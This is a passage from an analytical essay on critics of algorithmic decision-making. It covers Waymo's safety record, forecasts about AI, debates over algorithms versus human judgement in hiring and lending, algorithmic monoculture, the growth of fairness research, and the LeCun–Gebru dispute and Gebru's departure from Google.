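Broussard was most clearly wrong about self-driving cars. After an alarming ride in one, she concluded that "the cyborg future is not coming any time soon." According to Aggarwal, Broussard reasoned that a programmer can automate parking because it is a well-defined task, but that driving is too unpredictable. Heath reports that she called the push for self-driving cars a public health crisis.

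This view seemed sensible when the book appeared. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona a month earlier, and the Los Angeles Times (2018) wrote that Broussard's doubts about technology were now on everybody's mind. Wilson (2018), in *Artificial unintelligence*, predicted that Google's self-driving car would "go the way of Google Glass," the company's failed smart glasses.

Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It estimates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury, or about 180 instead of 1,020.

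Waymo made these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes enough detail for others to check the calculations. The human injury rate includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The comparison covers city streets, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. The data can't yet show much about deaths, because at the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance.

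So the prediction was wrong, at least for Waymo in the cities where it operates. Its cars look more like a public health benefit than a crisis, but judging other companies' cars would require separate evidence.

Waymo's record also includes failures that may not appear in crash statistics. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because some had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after that.

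Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query is not a finding of fault and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. By bus drivers' counts, human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. The regulator opened a separate investigation in January after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

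Other incidents fit Broussard's argument that computers struggle with situations their designers did not expect. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) describes an empty car in San Antonio that detected floodwater, registered that it might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo cars also entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, and the safety comparison leaves out freeways. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the construction-zone entries.

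Broussard recommended "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which people handle the cases that computers can't. Waymo does something similar, since its cars can request guidance from remote staff. The crash data also don't undermine her preference for spending more on public transport, because a safe robot taxi still takes up about as much road as any other car.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The line between narrow and general AI has also blurred. One language model can now translate a letter, write software and prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove. It would rarely make the "dead bathroom" mistake. Aggarwal took from the book that machines would never have consciousness, common sense or imagination. People still dispute whether a machine is conscious, but consciousness was never a good guide to which tasks a machine could do.

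The linguist Emily Bender still objects to treating AI as one thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term lumps together unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to software that supposedly recognizes criminals by their faces. This is less true than it was, because one language model now does many jobs that used to need separate programs. But her warning is still useful to buyers, since a model's success at mathematics is no evidence that another product can identify criminals.

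O'Neil made a bolder forecast in July 2026. When the host of the SuperDataScience Podcast asked her whether AI might soon do everything that a remote worker does on a computer, she called this "so beyond what I think is reasonable or plausible." She asked whether anyone would go to a restaurant because of a mouth-watering review by an AI. People probably wouldn't, since the AI has never eaten there, but her example doesn't apply to most digital work, which doesn't require tasting food.

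Her dismissal looks much too confident given what AI already does. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, told O'Neil that much of the technical advantage he had built up over 20 years had disappeared.

None of this is full automation, and O'Neil may be right in her weaker claim that AI will replace some digital work but not all of it. She also said that AI had already replaced customer service representatives, which is hard to reconcile with her view that it isn't really replacing workers.

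O'Neil's more interesting prediction is that AI will degrade jobs, an idea she borrows from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). The book describes how managers studied skilled metalworkers, wrote down what they knew and built it into machines. The remaining workers fed sheets of metal into the machines and were easy to replace. O'Neil expects the same to happen to office workers. Krohn's experience fits her prediction fairly well, since he still has a job but his skills are less scarce.

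Broussard's argument about choosing the right tool doesn't depend on any of these forecasts. A current AI system could write her inventory program in minutes and perhaps count books from photographs of the shelves, but Philadelphia would still have needed $68 million. Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that people should judge an algorithm by its effects in the world rather than by its accuracy scores (reported in Hendrix, 2026, *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*).

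### Are these systems dangerous because they work or because they fail?

Broussard mostly warns about technology that doesn't work. But the search engine Noble criticizes worked well enough for its advertisers, and the Polaroid camera Benjamin describes was dangerous in South Africa because it photographed dark skin successfully. O'Neil criticizes both tools that fail and tools that work. She calls the teacher scores nearly random, but accuses car insurers of being good at finding customers who won't shop around. More accurate scores would have helped Sarah Wysocki, but a more accurate model of who won't shop around would only make those drivers pay more.

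In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argue that researchers and regulators too often debate the ethics of a product without first asking whether it does what the seller claims. Some products attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have design mistakes, fail in real use or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Raji and her coauthors want companies to be required to show that their products work, and point out that consumer protection law already covers false claims.

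Many American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that the program missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. With so many missed cases, it would not have been a good program even if its error rates had been equal for Black and white patients.

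In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan (a coauthor of the fairness textbook) and Sayash Kapoor distinguish generative AI, which produces text and images, from predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to individual people. They think generative AI is often useful, though people misuse it, and they are much more doubtful about predictive AI.

Their doubts have good experimental support. In a contest whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for children at age 15, such as their school grades and whether their families had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models did only slightly better than a simple model that used four pieces of information. More computing power might not help much if the information that decides a child's future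 isn't in the data. But a weak forecast can still be useful if a caseworker's guess is worse.

Whether a system works also depends on who is judging it. O'Neil told Krohn that companies get away with bad customer service bots because people only call when they are desperate. Such a bot may do what the company bought it for even though it fails the caller.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, accuses critics of repeating the sellers' claims. He calls this "criti-hype", which Vice describes as doom-mongering that accepts a technology's advertised power and presents it as a threat. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a later essay in which Vinsel complains that researchers who say they care about harm prefer to study fashionable new technologies that hardly anyone uses yet.

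The charge is fair against Benjamin's mistaken account of a Chinese citizen score, but it doesn't fit most of O'Neil's and Noble's cases, which involved systems already in wide use. Broussard is the least guilty of the four, but she and Wilson were so used to exaggerated promises that they made the opposite mistake with driverless cars and underestimated a product that was going to work.

### *More Than a Glitch*

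Broussard's next book, *More Than a Glitch* (2023), is closer to the work of Noble and Benjamin. She argues that bias by race, gender and disability is part of how people build technology, not a passing fault. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much* (2023) summarizes her view that people are too eager to apply AI to social problems. Her examples include kidney tests that adjusted for race and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

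The International Baccalaureate, a high school diploma program, canceled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and calculated grades with a formula partly based on how earlier pupils at each school had done. Isabel Castañeda, a Colorado student who spoke Spanish at home, got a failing grade in Spanish. A formula like this can be fairly accurate on average and still badly wrong about a good student at a school with poor past results.

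Generative AI seems to have changed Broussard's examples more than her argument. When she returned to the podcast Keen On America sixteen months after an earlier appearance, the host summarized her position as "both nothing and everything has changed," meaning that AI was disrupting the world but still making inequality worse.

After treatment for breast cancer, Broussard noticed in her medical records that an AI had read her scans. She then tested an AI on her own scans to see how accurate such software was, as The Markup's *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* (2023) recounts. The program correctly marked the suspicious area, but it looked only at the images. She had imagined it would consider her whole medical history, as a doctor would.

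Later evidence on breast screening is encouraging for the human-computer partnership she recommends. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reported in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than those working without it, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, people tended to make the results worse, probably because they overruled it at the wrong times.

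## The case for algorithms over human judgement

When critics point out an algorithm's errors, its defenders ask what the people it replaced would have done. The economist Jason Collins (2017), in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, agreed with much of O'Neil's book but complained that it pays far more attention to software's errors than to human ones. He wanted to compare the available methods and pick the better one, while remembering that it might still not be very good. O'Neil had said in an interview that a flawed algorithm should often be replaced with a better one, but Collins found too little of this idea in the book.

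In *Want Less-Biased Decisions?* (2018), Alex Miller, a doctoral student in information systems, went further, writing that algorithms were less biased and more accurate than the people they were replacing. Miller cited five studies to show what happens when algorithms take over. But two of them, on bail hearings and company boards, used old records to estimate what a model would have chosen, and nobody had acted on the model's choices.

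The 2002 mortgage study examined software in use. It reported that automated systems predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters did, and that the extra accuracy let lenders approve more borrowers, especially from groups they had neglected. Some of its authors worked for Freddie Mac, the mortgage company that had built the software.

Miller's evidence on child welfare was a magazine article about Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores calls about children who may be in danger. The article concluded that the software was "less bad at weighing biases" than human screeners had been. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the software alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which the county investigated calls about Black and white children. Staff who could overrule it cut the gap to 9 percent. That finding favors the staff, but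 it doesn't show how well they screened calls before they had the software.

### How a model can be fairer than its examples

Miller's best evidence is a study by Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School, in which a software company let an algorithm choose whom to interview. The algorithm picked more people without personal referrals or degrees from prestigious universities than human screeners had, even though it had learned from the company's own past hiring.

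Suppose that recruiters interview 100 graduates of famous universities and 50 of them earn an offer. They also interview ten graduates of obscure universities, and seven earn an offer. A model that predicts whom the recruiters will interview will copy their preference for famous universities, but one that predicts who will earn an offer will favor graduates of obscure universities, because 70 percent of those interviewed earned one, compared with 50 percent of those from famous universities.

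The admissions program at St George's was the first kind of model, so it could not have improved on the selectors it imitated. Cowgill argued that the second kind benefits from human inconsistency. If the recruiters had never interviewed anyone from an obscure university, the model would have had no successful candidates from such universities to learn from.

Laura Hudson, a journalist who replied to O'Neil in 2017, objected that even a biased person can take a chance on someone and a machine can't. Cowgill's algorithm took a chance on more candidates than the recruiters did, but it relied on data from chances the recruiters had already taken. A company that leaves all its screening to software may stop taking new chances.

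### Cheaper loans and banned predictors

Collins thinks O'Neil overlooks people who get loans because of a model. They will probably never know that an older method would have refused them, whereas someone whom a model wrongly rejects may find out and complain, as Kyle Behm did. Collins's example is one of O'Neil's own cases, the payday lender ZestFinance, which looked for every sign of creditworthiness it could find, including whether applicants used capital letters correctly and read the terms and conditions. O'Neil objected that people with poor spelling, who are more likely to be poor, would pay more. Collins replied that the company typically charged 60 percent less than the industry standard, so even poor spellers were probably paying less than they would have elsewhere.

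If he is right, these borrowers gained, though the loans were still expensive. A common payday fee of $15 per $100 for two weeks comes to 390 percent a year, and a fee 60 percent lower to 156 percent. O'Neil can still argue that spelling is an unfair reason to charge one poor borrower more than another, but removing the model would not necessarily help either of them.

Collins also accuses O'Neil of criticizing poor predictors without considering why companies use them. O'Neil points out that personality tests, like the one Behm took, are only a third as predictive as cognitive tests. Yet she approves of the 1971 Supreme Court decision behind the disparate impact doctrine, which discouraged employers from using cognitive tests. Employers can still defend a test as relevant to the job, but many would rather avoid a lawsuit.

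Withholding information from decision-makers can backfire. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications before and after New Jersey and New York City stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it. Employers who could no longer ask about criminal records had apparently started using race to guess who had one.

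The argument is weaker for cognitive tests. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalyzed decades of research and found that these tests predict job performance less well than psychologists had thought, and less well than interviews in which every candidate answers the same questions. So an employer who gives up the test has a good alternative, although interviewing thousands of people costs much more than testing them.

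### Is software easier to correct than people?

Sendhil Mullainathan's *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares two studies he worked on. The first, a résumé experiment that Benjamin cites, found discrimination on average but could not identify which employers discriminated. Even if it had identified them, nobody knows a reliable way to change a recruiter's mind. The other study found racial bias in a hospital algorithm, and he and his colleagues soon had a prototype of a repaired version.

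Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019) developed this into a legal argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A manager can say that a rejected applicant seemed a poor fit, and no court can rerun the interview with an applicant of another race. But the builders of a model have to specify what it predicts and which data it uses, so an investigator can question those choices. They added that this requires laws that make companies keep the evidence and hand it over. They also thought it naive, even dangerous, to assume that an algorithm is objective.

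People may also notice bias more readily in software. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* reports Carey Morewedge's finding that people saw more of their biases in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were the same. This could help an organization recognize a problem it had been ignoring. It also supports Miller's suspicion that people judge algorithms more harshly than they judge themselves.

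A study of hiring software shows how much an outsider can learn. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained four years of records, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers, from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by having them play online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell the employer's current staff from other people by how they played.

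Across all the jobs, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a gap small enough to satisfy the federal guideline. The company's own researchers had published a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, 10.6 percent of the jobs failed the guideline for Black applicants, even though pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from every model. Bommasani's team also had the company run about 1,000 applicants through 495 models to see what would have happened if everyone had applied everywhere, which nobody could do with 495 recruiters.

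Bommasani and colleagues could do their study only because pymetrics agreed to share its data, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had recommended this kind of voluntary access in another reply to O'Neil, because he feared that requiring official approval for each change would slow repairs. Houston's teachers, however, had to sue over a secret formula, and Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider making access compulsory.

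### Better data, competition and equality

Daniel Castro, who works at a think tank that promotes the use of data, argued in *Data Detractors Are Wrong* that the remedy for a biased algorithm is better data and a better algorithm. He also expected competition to help. If some lenders avoided minority borrowers with good credit, rivals could profit by lending to them. He added that programmers can change code in days or weeks, whereas social attitudes take decades to change, and pointed out that Google altered its search engine 500 to 600 times a year.

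Better data would help a model trained on too few dark-skinned faces, but more arrest records won't help one that predicts arrests instead of crime. Competition works if a rival lender can identify good borrowers whom others reject, as ZestFinance tried to do. Programmers can change code quickly, but a company can take much longer to decide to change it, as shown by the decade between Google's fix for searches about Black girls and its fix for searches about Latina girls.

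The law professor Orly Lobel makes a more ambitious case in *The Equality Machine* (2022). She wants organizations to use software against discrimination, for example to find unexplained pay gaps or job advertisements whose wording puts women off. She also argues that strict privacy rules can hide discrimination by preventing anyone from collecting the data that would reveal it. The pymetrics study supports this argument, since about 60 percent of the applicants had no race on record and the researchers think they missed some disparities as a result.

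Sanchez, who specializes in surveillance, warns that organizations that collect data for a good purpose may later use it for something else, or lose it to hackers or the police. A record of every employee's race and pay could help a regulator find discrimination, but a manager could use employees' health records to decide whom to get rid of.

### Are the worst cases the government's fault?

Caleb Watney, who blamed government purchasing for the harms in O'Neil's essay, wanted rules that depend on what an algorithm does. He worried more about a program that can lengthen a prison sentence than one that suggests people to date. He proposed that governments publish the code of any software they use to take away people's rights. He also warned against "bias fatalism," the belief that bias is inevitable and not worth fighting.

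A case from Arkansas fits his account. The state began using software to decide how much home care disabled people should get, and it cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, by at least 20 hours a week. Nobody could tell her why, and she had no competing agency to turn to. A lawsuit eventually revealed that the program contained mistakes affecting people with cerebral palsy or diabetes.

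Watney's trust in private companies is harder to justify in hiring. Hiring-software companies sell to employers, so competition gives them little reason to worry about the applicants their software wrongly rejects.

### What the comparison leaves out

Rachel Thomas, a mathematician and data scientist, replied that Miller had answered only the charge of bias, when critics had also called algorithms opaque and unaccountable. She argued that organizations often buy software to save money, so they apply it to far more people than a human could judge and leave out the appeals process, which would cost extra. She also repeated O'Neil's observation that rich people tend to get personal attention while machines process everyone else.

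The point about appeals is strongest for decisions about benefits and about people who already have a job, since applicants turned down by a human recruiter could rarely appeal either. The point about the poor has become less true, at least in hiring. Most of the jobs in the pymetrics study were white-collar, and most of the employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion.

In 2026 a listener to the SuperDataScience Podcast asked O'Neil whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. She called it a fair question and said she favored testing both. She was bewildered that companies replace people with software without first running the two side by side. She said Washington's school officials had skipped that comparison because they could not agree on which older way of judging teachers was best.

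Under her proposal, an organization would have to define a good decision before it buys anything. Running both methods isn't quite enough, though, because nobody learns how the people rejected by both would have done. To find out, an employer would have to hire a few of them. Cowgill's experiment came closer to this than most comparisons, because the company randomly picked applicants the algorithm rated highly and interviewed them whatever the recruiters thought.

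### Ten employers and one model

Collins partly agrees with O'Neil about scale. A good borrower whom one lender misjudges can try another, but if every lender uses the same score, they all make the same mistake. He concedes that the world before algorithms, for all its flaws, may have given people more chances to find someone who judged them correctly.

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is one in five.

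Real recruiters do not err independently, because they share prejudices. If a tenth of qualified applicants have a foreign accent, and every recruiter wrongly rejects 90 percent of them but only about 12 percent of the others, the overall error rate is still 20 percent.

| Who decides | Average wrongful rejections in ten applications | Rejected by all ten, per million qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
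| Ten independent recruiters | 2 | 0.1 |
| Ten recruiters with the same prejudice | 2 | 35,000 |
| One shared model | 2 | 200,000 |

A study of any single employer would find the same error rate in all three cases. The prejudiced recruiters shut out 35 percent of people with an accent completely. A shared model would improve on that if it made its mistakes evenly, shutting out 20 percent, but it would shut out 90 percent if it had learned the recruiters' prejudice.

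Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this kind of calculation is misleading because it lets the number of people hired depend on how employers choose. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a model, although sharing one changes which ten. The second employer can't hire the first one's favorite, so it moves down the list.

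Employers that use different models can also leave out a good candidate. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates Ann, Bea, Carl and another ranks them Carl, Bea, Ann. If each hires only its top choice, Ann and Carl get jobs and Bea does not, despite coming second on both lists. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, Bea again goes without a job.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared models cause unemployment. It works less well for loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed and a bank can lend to anyone it expects to repay. It also doesn't answer the objection of the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that they consider it unfair to exclude the same person everywhere, even if the model is accurate overall.

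Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent model would take into account a new qualification or good performance in a job. The pymetrics models used neither. They reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so if someone played badly in January, the results could still count against them in November.

In the pymetrics records, 4 percent of people who applied for ten jobs were not recommended for any of them. If the ten decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, in which the rejections looked independent.

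The contrast is weaker than it seems, because the experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally appealing. The companies therefore had little reason to agree on which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters would often agree about the weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how good the pymetrics applicants were.

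Their simulation is also more reassuring than the 4 percent figure. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 of the 495 models, though a recommendation only meant that a recruiter would see the application. But to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, an applicant would have needed to send 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

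Sharing a model can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group of firms can make worse hires overall by adopting one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before. When firms judge separately, one may recognize a good candidate whom another has missed, but firms that share an algorithm also share its mistakes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later mathematical paper, puts a limit on such losses and concludes that, in the markets it models, sharing doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. An applicant whom the shared model misjudges may still do very badly.

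Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to a different worry, that a shared model will stop discovering good people. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring website may move it down the list, and then nobody sees it. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. They were more likely to end up wrong about which was better when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

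A model can avoid this by giving extra credit to candidates about whom it has little data. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study using data from a Fortune 500 company in which such a model chose a more diverse group than models that picked the candidates with the highest estimates. The model would be designed to take the kind of chances on candidates that Cowgill's recruiters took by accident. It is hard to persuade an employer to pay for this, because the employer bears the cost of a bad interview while every other firm using the model learns from the result.

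## How computer scientists and technology companies responded

Some computer scientists were already studying unfair algorithms when the four books came out. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) dates the first workshop on fairness in machine learning to 2014, two years before O'Neil's book. In 2018 the workshop grew into a conference, now called FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) counts 186 full-length papers from the conference's first four years, about 47 a year. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts 515 from 2022 to 2024, about 172 a year.

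The books may have helped the field grow, but news investigations seem to have had more influence on what researchers studied. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviewed 1,570 papers from computer science and law. Papers about criminal risk scores became more common after the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS in 2016, as did papers about hiring after Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favored men. Only three papers focused on insurance, one of O'Neil's main cases, and six on advertising. Most papers didn't focus on a particular use of algorithms, but the share with such a focus rose from 12 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2023.

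### Were academics asleep at the wheel?

O'Neil annoyed many of these researchers in November 2017 with a *New York Times* article, *The Ivory Tower Can't Keep Ignoring Tech*. She wrote that academics had been "asleep at the wheel" while lobbyists explained algorithms to lawmakers. She thought that professors had trouble getting companies' data and that universities couldn't match the industry's salaries. She wanted a new institute to study the subject.

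The replies came quickly. Members of a research center at Cambridge said in *The Study of Technology* (2017), a letter to the newspaper, that scholars had been studying these questions for decades. The editor of a journal on science and technology commented under *Op-Ed in the NY Times* (2017), O'Neil's blog post about the article, that the journal had been publishing such work for 45 years and had recently devoted an issue to algorithms. Another commenter listed existing conferences and university courses on fairness.

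The computer scientists Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues argued in *CCC Responds to New York Times Article* (2017) that holding algorithms to account requires mathematical definitions of fairness. They admitted that this sounds impossible, but said that defining privacy mathematically had once sounded impossible too. Researchers had since invented differential privacy, a way to measure and limit how much anyone can learn about one person from statistics about a group, and Apple and Google were using it.

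The comparison is encouraging but not very close. People mostly agree on what it means for a stranger to learn their medical history, but they disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, as the example of the hundred applicants showed, and a definition can't settle that disagreement. Mynatt and colleagues themselves described the work on fairness as being at an early stage.

O'Neil was wrong that academics had ignored the subject, and had reason to know it, having blogged about Barocas and Selbst's paper three years earlier. She told the commenters that she regretted not mentioning the people in the field. Her main target, she said, had been university administrations that sideline them, so that the average computer science student never hears their perspective. This argument is better than the one she made in the newspaper, and several of her critics agreed with it. One wrote that most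 computer scientists had ignored scholars of technology and society until the public forced them to pay attention.

### Talks, courses and a film

O'Neil had also been making her case directly to programmers. *Weapons of mass instruction* (2017), an article in the magazine of the analytics association INFORMS, reported that her book had caused "quite a stir" among people who work in analytics. That fall she spoke at Strata, a large data industry conference in New York. *Who Controls Our Algorithmic Future?* (Woodie, 2017) described her talk as a dire warning about algorithms going haywire.

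Her advice to programmers was fairly modest. She told the Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language, that she didn't want data scientists to be "de facto policy makers." She said they should explain to officials that a model can make more false positives or more false negatives, let the officials choose, and then "translate moral decisions into code." She also complained about online contests in which programmers compete to build the most accurate model. The organizers decide what counts as success, so contestants never practice making that decision, which she considers the hard part.

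In spring 2020, Benjamin gave a keynote called *2020 Vision* at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the abstract, she asked listeners to question the technologies they built as well as the ones they bought. She told the audience that "computational depth without historic or sociological depth is superficial learning," a pun on deep learning, the technique most of them worked on. AIhub's *Summarising the keynotes at ICLR* (2020) describes her complaint that society invests heavily in technology and too little in people. She later gave a lecture for Microsoft Research called *The New Jim Code*.

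The documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) brought O'Neil, Noble and Broussard to a much larger audience. All three appear in it, but its main subject is Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who found that face-detection software didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru had then tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The worst was wrong about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. AIhub's *AI in tweets* (2020) includes the film in a list of things to watch, alongside a tutorial by Gebru.

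The books also changed some teaching. *Beyond case studies* (2023) argues that data science students should learn some of the social theory that helped O'Neil, Benjamin and Buolamwini notice problems, instead of only discussing those problems. According to Digital Humanities Now, Colin Rhinesmith, who taught library science at Simmons University, started to assign Black feminist scholarship after deciding he had been wrong in a Twitter argument related to Noble's book. Neither example shows how common such courses are.

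### Do technical papers use the books or just cite them?

Researchers cite the books. Lund and Wang (2022), in *What Does Information Science Offer for Data Science Research?*, reported that Noble's book had more than 3,000 citations. But a researcher may cite one of these books only as a source for the claim that algorithms can be biased.

Nobody seems to have measured how technical papers use these four books, but studies of related questions suggest that many make little use of such work. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. It found that the papers' reasons for studying bias were often vague, and that their methods fitted those reasons poorly and did not engage with relevant work from other fields.

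*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) reviews 30 papers that cite scholarship on intersectionality, the idea that racism and sexism can combine to harm Black women in ways that neither would alone. Noble relies on this idea. Most of the papers reduced it to making error rates more equal for smaller groups, such as Black women rather than all women. Measuring those error rates is useful, and Buolamwini and Gebru's study depended on it, but it doesn't address Noble's questions about who owns the search engine and who profits from it.

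Noble's own term, "algorithmic oppression," has not caught on either. Hampton (2021), in *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression*, complained that researchers still preferred "algorithmic bias," which sounds like something an engineer could fix. One exception is *Decolonial AI* (2020), which researchers at Google's DeepMind helped write. It takes the idea of algorithmic oppression from Noble and others and extends it beyond the United States.

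The wider field of machine learning paid little attention to the social effects of its work. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examines 100 of the most cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 and finds that 71 percent mentioned no social need for the work and 98 percent mentioned no possible harm. Half of the papers came out before any of the books, so the findings are better evidence of what the four critics' intended audience was like than of whether the critics reached it.

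People at FAccT also had doubts about their own work. Laufer and colleagues found that 69 percent of the conference's early papers addressed fairness, mostly unequal outcomes between groups, and that few addressed regulation. They also surveyed people connected with the conference. One complained about a habit of making small improvements to technologies without asking whether anyone should use them, a criticism close to Benjamin's. Another was tired of belonging to "a community of people that complains about stuff." Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so these views may not be typical.

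### LeCun, Gebru and the blurry photograph

In June 2020 somebody gave a blurry picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns blurry photographs into sharp ones, and it produced a picture of a white man. PULSE can't recover the original face, because many different faces look the same when blurred. It searches through faces that an image generator can produce and picks one that would match the blurry picture if it were blurred too. The generator had been trained on photographs of mostly white people.

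Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained on Twitter that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased," and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who was co-leading Google's team on AI ethics, replied that people "can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She told him to learn from Benjamin, pointing out that she and others had brought Benjamin to LeCun's own conference. (He was president of ICLR.)

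LeCun answered that he had been talking about this one program. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, reproduces much of the exchange, including his list of other sources of bias, such as the goal that programmers give a system and how people use it. But he maintained that data was now the main source, because modern systems learn for themselves which features of a picture to consider. Programmers used to choose those features by hand, which let their own biases in.

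Other researchers objected that the choice of method still matters. El Mahdi El Mhamdi gave the example of how a program measures its errors. Suppose that 70 of the 100 faces matching a blurry picture have light skin, with a brightness of 80, and 30 have dark skin, with a brightness of 40. A program that minimizes its squared error will guess the average, 68. One that minimizes its absolute error will guess the median, 80, and ignore the darker faces. PULSE doesn't work like this, and El Mhamdi had predicted that the second method would make more people look Black, which is the reverse of what happens in this example. But he was right that different methods can produce different results from the same data.

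LeCun was probably right that the training photographs were the main reason Obama came out white. The Duke researchers also thought they were the likely cause, though they didn't rule out others. Gebru was asking a broader question, about why such systems harm people, and on that she had the better argument. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter in an AI newsletter, describes a hypothetical case in which lenders use perfectly unbiased data to set the interest on payday loans. The model could be accurate for everybody and still make poor borrowers poorer, and many of those borrowers would be Black.

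LeCun and Gebru never discussed this. LeCun ended a 17-tweet thread by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion, and Gebru said she had better things to do. Some researchers accused him of lecturing a Black woman about her own specialty, while others thought he was being polite to people determined to misread him. VentureBeat reports that LeCun later said he admired Gebru's work, and that a Facebook vice president apologized for how the conversation had escalated.

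### Gebru's departure from Google

Six months later Gebru no longer worked at Google. She and several colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, software that was becoming central to Google's business. They warned that such models absorb prejudice from the internet, use a lot of energy and produce fluent text that people may mistake for a sign of understanding. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

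Google said that the paper ignored recent research on reducing these problems and that Gebru had submitted it too late for a proper review. It also said that she had set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and that the company had rejected these conditions and accepted her resignation. Gebru denied resigning and said that Google had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest by December 15.

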